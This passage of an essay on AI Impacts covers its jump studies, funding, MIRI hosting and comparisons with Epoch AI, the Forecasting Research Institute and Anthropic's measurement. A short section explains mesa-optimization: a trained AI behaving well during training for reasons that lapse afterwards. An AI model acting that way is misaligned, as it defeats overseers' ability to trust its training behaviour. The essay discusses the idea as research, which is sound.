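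The choice of earlier trend can matter just as much. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of trend if ships had been growing exponentially. But the Royal Navy ships that the group used for comparison had been growing along a steeper curve, a hyperbola, which reduces the jump to between 11 and 13 years. Grace's rounded figures for explosives show the same problem. Power per weight rose from about half that of TNT to twice that of TNT over roughly a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 times that of TNT in 1945. Extending the earlier rise exponentially gives a jump of nearly 6,000 years, while extending it in a straight line gives about three million. Nuclear weapons are an enormous jump either way, but in less extreme cases, whether there was a jump at all can depend on the choice of trend.

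### From other technologies to AI

When Filan asked Grace in 2021 why the group looked at so many other technologies, she replied that the right evidence depends on the claim. Someone who says AI will advance quickly because it is already advancing quickly should look at AI. But if the claim is that a technology is likely to make a huge jump, it is natural to check whether technologies do that, and then whether AI differs from them in a way that would make their history a poor guide. There are also far more cases outside AI to learn from.

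Grace gave the example of a common belief that AI goes quickly from mediocre human to superhuman performance, as it supposedly has in narrow tasks. The group found that programs took about 30 years to go from beginner to top human level at chess and at Go, and 38 years at draughts. Image recognition took only about three years, though she considered human performance on that task hard to measure.

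Her reply works well against general claims, but a specific argument about AI could outweigh the historical record. In 1940, someone relying on the history of explosives would have expected more small improvements, but a physicist who understood nuclear fission had good reason to expect something different. Grace accepts a version of this point. She told Filan that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would be strange enough that the record of other technologies could not rule it out. She hoped the studies would help with an earlier stage, by showing whether AI's ability to do AI research was likely to appear suddenly or gradually.

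Only two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition, for which the group had just two years of earlier competition results to compare with AlexNet, the influential 2012 system.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them hard to detect in a field that is already moving fast. Grace told Wiblin in 2018 that the computing power used to train prominent AI systems was doubling every three and a half months. On that trend, a thousandfold increase overnight would count as less than three years of progress. A finding of "no discontinuity" in AI could therefore be consistent with changes most people would consider very abrupt.

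Some recent results on single tests look abrupt. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that the best models had gone in six months from struggling to beat the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 percent of runs at the basic difficulty. A win rate can rise steeply even when the underlying skill improves gradually, as the transatlantic speed record did when aircraft gained enough range.

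The group's method cannot measure the size of a jump on a new benchmark with no earlier trend. AI Impacts excludes any point with fewer than two earlier ones, because there is no past rate of progress from which to calculate how many years early the result arrived. This problem may become more common. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If evaluators keep having to replace their tests, there will be fewer long trends to compare new results with.

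### Generalists, short calculations and web pages

Grace told Filan that the group tended towards historical projects partly because she had no background in machine learning and was less able to carry out or supervise technical ones. In 2022 she wrote that she was not an expert on anything, as far as she knew. Her *Why work at AI Impacts?* (2022) describes work involving eighteenth-century cotton exports, computer hardware design and papers on the energy efficiency of albatrosses. A historian of cotton would probably have handled the cotton gin records better, but few specialists would have compared gins with bridges and syphilis treatments on the same scale.

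The group published each case as a page on its website. These pages had replaced the founders' structured cases and were looser in form. Filan observed that academics prefer longer, more closely connected work, while AI Impacts was happy to answer one question and move on to something unrelated. Grace thought academics often start with a good method and look for questions it can answer. She said her group started with the question and used whatever method it could find, "which is often a bad method". She admitted that this comparison might be unfair to academics.

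She had found the 2016 survey paper much harder to write than a web page. She wasn't quite sure why, but one reason she gave Wiblin was that a mistake in joint work affects other people, whereas on her own site she could decide how to write. Web pages are also easier to correct, and AI Impacts was still updating its nuclear case study six years after publishing it on 31 December 2014.

The group can post a page without a journal referee's approval, which is a drawback. It warned that its collection probably contained many minor errors, judging by how often it had found and corrected them. Grace still expected the main result to hold. In 2020 she wrote that she would be surprised if further work added or removed more than three of the ten large jumps.

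The work was also much slower than the group intended. The group had planned to rely on quick calculations, but Grace wrote in 2022 that "we usually fail at this so far", because investigations often grew into large clusters of pages before any went online. She regarded long projects as a failure. The study of jumps had taken at least five years and several researchers, and she suspected that they had spent too much of that time on details such as anomalies in old cotton export records.

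The group made less progress on the larger questions as a result. It produced a page of arguments for and against a jump in AI around human level, which Grace considered one of its most useful pages for other people. But many other top-level pages were still missing, and in 2022 she described many of the site's trees of questions as "very incomplete". She said that without those pages, anyone who isn't already working on the larger question would find it hard to use a fact about cotton gins.

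## How has the group fared, and how do other arrangements compare?

AI Impacts has never been large. It had about two full-time equivalents in 2018 and four full-time staff in October 2023, but by late November 2026 it listed only one researcher, Katja Grace, and two support staff. One of its main funders nevertheless recommended slightly more money for it in 2026 than in 2023.

### Money and staff

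The early grants were small. In July 2015 Grace announced on the AI Impacts blog that the Future of Humanity Institute had given $8,700 for work until September, and that the Future of Life Institute had also made a grant. Open Philanthropy first supported the group in December 2016 and later renewed its support with $100,000 over two years, routed through MIRI.

By July 2022 the group had received at least $955,000 from four funders, based on the totals in the EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*. More than $450,000 came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises donors such as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on which grants to make. The Future Fund had given $250,000, Open Philanthropy more than $180,000 and Effective Altruism Funds $75,000.

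In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that AI Impacts receive $162,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $179,000 from Tallinn. The institute's share is probably the general support listed in its *2023 Grants*. The fund lists nothing for AI Impacts in its 2024 and 2025 rounds. In 2026 it recommended $112,000 from Tallinn and $239,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Paying survey respondents can use up much of such funding. If all 2,778 respondents in 2023 accepted the $50 on offer, the payments alone came to nearly $139,000.

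In March 2022, Grace said AI Impacts had two full-time people and various occasional ones. She thought it had worked better one summer when it had seven people, and she was starting a hiring round, hoping to have at least four soon. By October 2023, the AI Impacts wiki listed four full-time staff: Rick Korzekwa, Zach Stein-Perlman, Harlan Stewart and Jeffrey Heninger. The group's staff page now lists all four as past contributors.

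AI Impacts does not appear to have published a reason for the contraction. The two rounds without a recommendation fall within the same period, but the fund's list doesn't show whether the group applied, and it doesn't cover other donors. It is also unclear when each person left.

The group has published little recently. In mid-April 2026, the newest post on its blog was Grace's survey FAQ from October 2025. By comparison, the blog had ten posts between February and mid-July 2015.

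### MIRI as host

Because MIRI hosts AI Impacts, the group's few researchers don't have to set up and run their own charity. This arrangement is common in AI safety. Dozens of projects in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round receive their money through another organisation, and MIRI hosts at least one other project, the Eisenstat Research Program.

A host is legally responsible for a project's money, which gives it some power over the project even if it never uses that power. Nothing in the public record shows MIRI choosing AI Impacts' questions or changing its findings, and there is no published agreement on what would happen if the two disagreed.

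MIRI supplied some of AI Impacts' early material, including a set of AI predictions that MIRI had collected a couple of years before AI Impacts analysed it in 2015. But Grace has disputed ideas that were influential at MIRI. Eliezer Yudkowsky had long argued that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on the full scale of intelligence, so AI could cross it quickly. Grace wrote in 2022 that the two are "probably not really right next to each other" on natural objective measures, and that many arguments for a jump around human level made little sense to her.

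MIRI has changed a great deal since it took the project in. In early 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that it had adopted a new strategy in 2023. MIRI now wanted to make major governments more likely to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and to explain its view of the danger to a broad audience. It thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It would continue some research, but probably as a lower priority, so the technical work it had once put ahead of forecasting was no longer its main concern.

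This could be awkward for AI Impacts, because an organisation campaigning for a halt has an obvious interest in the results of a survey about extinction. AI Impacts wants people to trust it as an unbiased source. Grace wrote in 2022 that the group was unlikely to look for the best way to "convince people of AI risk", and would instead try to establish whether the risk exists.

The published results don't suggest that this interest shaped them. The median probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent, far below what MIRI expects, and in 2023 slightly more respondents wanted faster progress than wanted slower progress. Other researchers can check these figures because the group released the anonymised data. As of mid-April 2026, they could not check the 2024 survey, the first since MIRI announced its new strategy, because the group had not yet posted the results on its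 blog.

Damage to the group's reputation seems a more likely problem than interference. Readers who distrust MIRI may dismiss a survey without looking at the data once they learn where its organisers work. Grace's 2022 experiment with logos offers little reassurance, because it tested whether researchers would take a survey, not whether readers would believe one. A host with no position on halting AI would help, though readers would still associate the group with people who worry about AI because of its funders and its roots in effective altruism.

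### Grace's case for understanding the situation

Grace's 2022 essay also argued that forecasting deserved more people. She divided work on AI risk into "intervening", which includes technical safety research and AI governance, and "understanding the situation", which covers questions such as how quickly AI will advance, what might destroy humanity, and whether AI systems would be safe if they did not pursue goals. She guessed that the next person to join the field, if they had general skills, would add more by improving everyone's understanding than by joining the best available intervention, though she said she went back and forth on this.

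She compared understanding to science and strategy to engineering. Strategy is about deciding what to do, and people who start there may take too much for granted. They might ask how bad it would be if the other side won an AI arms race before establishing that there is an arms race, or that countries are the relevant competitors.

Her most persuasive evidence is a set of examples in which different forecasts favour different plans. If advanced AI is five years away, it makes sense to work with the people likely to build it and to try to align systems much like the current ones. With twenty years, there is time for more basic research and for building relationships with institutions. With a hundred, people could work on nearer technologies and on how society responds to risks in general. The speed of the transition also matters. If it takes decades, engineers can improve safety by building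 systems, watching them fail and correcting them, but a very sudden transition would require a working solution in advance.

A forecast can help with these choices only if it is precise enough to favor one over another. The group's 2023 survey gave dates of 2040, 2057 or 2116, depending on how the group asked about human-level performance. A funder could not use those dates to choose between a twenty-year plan and a hundred-year one. But Grace's argument does not depend entirely on dates. Better evidence on how AI might cause harm could be useful even if the arrival date of human-level AI remained uncertain.

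She also guessed that ten to a hundred times as much labour went into intervening as into understanding. She had not measured this carefully and did not know the right division, but the imbalance seemed too great to her. The ratio is weak evidence by itself, since many fields need far more people to apply knowledge than to produce it. Her comparison with climate change is more helpful. Large numbers of climate scientists have worked on that problem for decades, whereas much of the thinking about AI's future came from people writing blogs and talking at parties. AI Impacts had also listed about a hundred possible projects, so she did not think the field was running out of useful work.

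Grace gave mesa-optimization as a counter-example to a strict division between the two kinds of work. Mesa-optimization is the possibility that training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, and that this goal differs from the one the training rewarded. An AI trained to do well on tests might then behave well during training for reasons that no longer apply afterwards. Grace called the idea a great contribution to understanding the situation, and noted that it came from a "broadly intervention-oriented organization".

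One example can't show how often this happens, and Grace treated it as an exception. But it fits Muehlhauser's earlier expectation that some strategic insights would come only from technical work. It also matters more for AI Impacts than for a group that employs machine learning researchers, because AI Impacts lacked expertise in AI, as Grace had said the year before. She makes a reasonable case in her essay for putting more people on these questions, but many of those people may be more useful at organisations that also build or test AI systems.

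### Three other arrangements

Forecasting has grown since Grace wrote, and other organisations have arranged it differently. Epoch AI is a separate institute that collects and analyses data on AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel and compares its predictions with events. Developers such as Anthropic also measure their own models, including ones that outsiders cannot use.

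| | Independence | Technical access | Who does the work | Are forecasts scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Own agenda, but hosted by MIRI | Public data and researchers' answers | One researcher and two support staff | Rarely, since most are long-range |
| Epoch AI | Own corporation | Public data and its own tests of models | Data and AI researchers | Yes, for some short-range forecasts |
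| Forecasting Research Institute | Separate institute | Public data and experts' answers | Institute staff and a large outside panel | Yes, as outcomes become known |
| Measurement at Anthropic | Controlled by the developer | Internal models and data | Company staff, with some outside evaluators | Mostly measures current progress |

Epoch AI also began with a host organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a $600,000 grant to Epoch in 2024 through the research organisation Rethink Priorities. By 2026 Epoch was receiving money through its own corporation, and the fund's recommendations that year came to $646,000 for Epoch and $351,000 for AI Impacts.

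Epoch AI's work addresses a weakness in AI Impacts' study of technological jumps: the size of a jump could vary enormously depending on which earlier trend the researchers chose. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several candidate curves to four measures of AI capability and compares how well each curve predicts data not used to fit it, which gives a reason to prefer one trend over another. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributes to reasoning models.

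The other weakness was that new tests have no history. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by combining many benchmarks, using a statistical method called item response theory. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method places models and benchmarks on the same scale, so researchers can estimate a model's ability from whichever tests it has taken. They can then drop an old benchmark without ending the trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Anthropic, an AI developer, has since adapted this outside group's method for its own evaluations and added internal benchmarks.

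### Asking the same people again

AI Impacts drew a fresh sample of researchers for each survey. In its three-year panel, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys many of the same people repeatedly, which makes it easier to tell whether individuals have changed their minds. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

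The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a round, ending in May, in which 264 experts and superforecasters reconsidered a question from the previous summer about AI's importance by 2040. On a ten-point scale, where 8 corresponds to a technology of the century such as electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

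The panel also forecast when AI would outperform a very good professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical job. Assuming that most panellists come to agree before 2100 that such AI exists, the median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047. This milestone is easier to reach than the high-level machine intelligence in AI Impacts' surveys, which includes physical tasks, yet the experts' date is later than the 2047 forecast from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Because the two groups answered different questions, the later date does not establish that the panel is more sceptical.

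The panel has also had wording problems. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* described an error involving a question in which panellists predicted how others would judge an outcome. The institute revised its report after the criticism.

Repeated questions are most useful when some of the answers can soon be checked. In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14 percent on a hard programming benchmark in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The institute plans to identify the panellists who are most accurate on such questions and see what they believe about other topics.

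A separate exercise shows what that approach might miss. Epoch AI, with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, checked predictions that 421 people had made about AI in 2025.

| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
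| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results fairly well but did much worse on revenue and public opinion. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, but correcting that figure would not have eliminated the error. Most of the group were AI enthusiasts or junior professionals whom the AI Digest had reached through social media and its newsletter. Half of the group expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

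People who expected it by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later, so one year of results did little to show which group was right about the long run. Predicting test scores accurately also doesn't show that someone is right about how much those scores matter.

### Measuring from inside a developer

Developers can see information that surveys and public benchmarks don't provide, such as pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. For each piece of text, the model assigns a probability p to what actually comes next. The loss is the average of −log p, so a lower loss means better prediction.

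In November OpenAI published this measure for 13 models, using a private dataset from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A year at the new rate would put AI about six years ahead of the old trend, which is too little to count as a "substantial" discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure. Outsiders could not have seen the change until OpenAI chose to release the data.

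OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considered loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing limits on it, since it does not capture what models learn later through reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss alone could encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

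This kind of access comes with a conflict of interest. Anthropic sells the models it measures, and its chief executive has called for developers to coordinate on slowing frontier AI development, so its figures also bear on a policy it supports. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also planned to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

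For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used internal evidence from Anthropic to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. AI Impacts tries to explain its reasoning well enough for a non-expert to verify it. METR could not fully do that here, but AI Impacts has never had comparable access to a developer's internal evidence.
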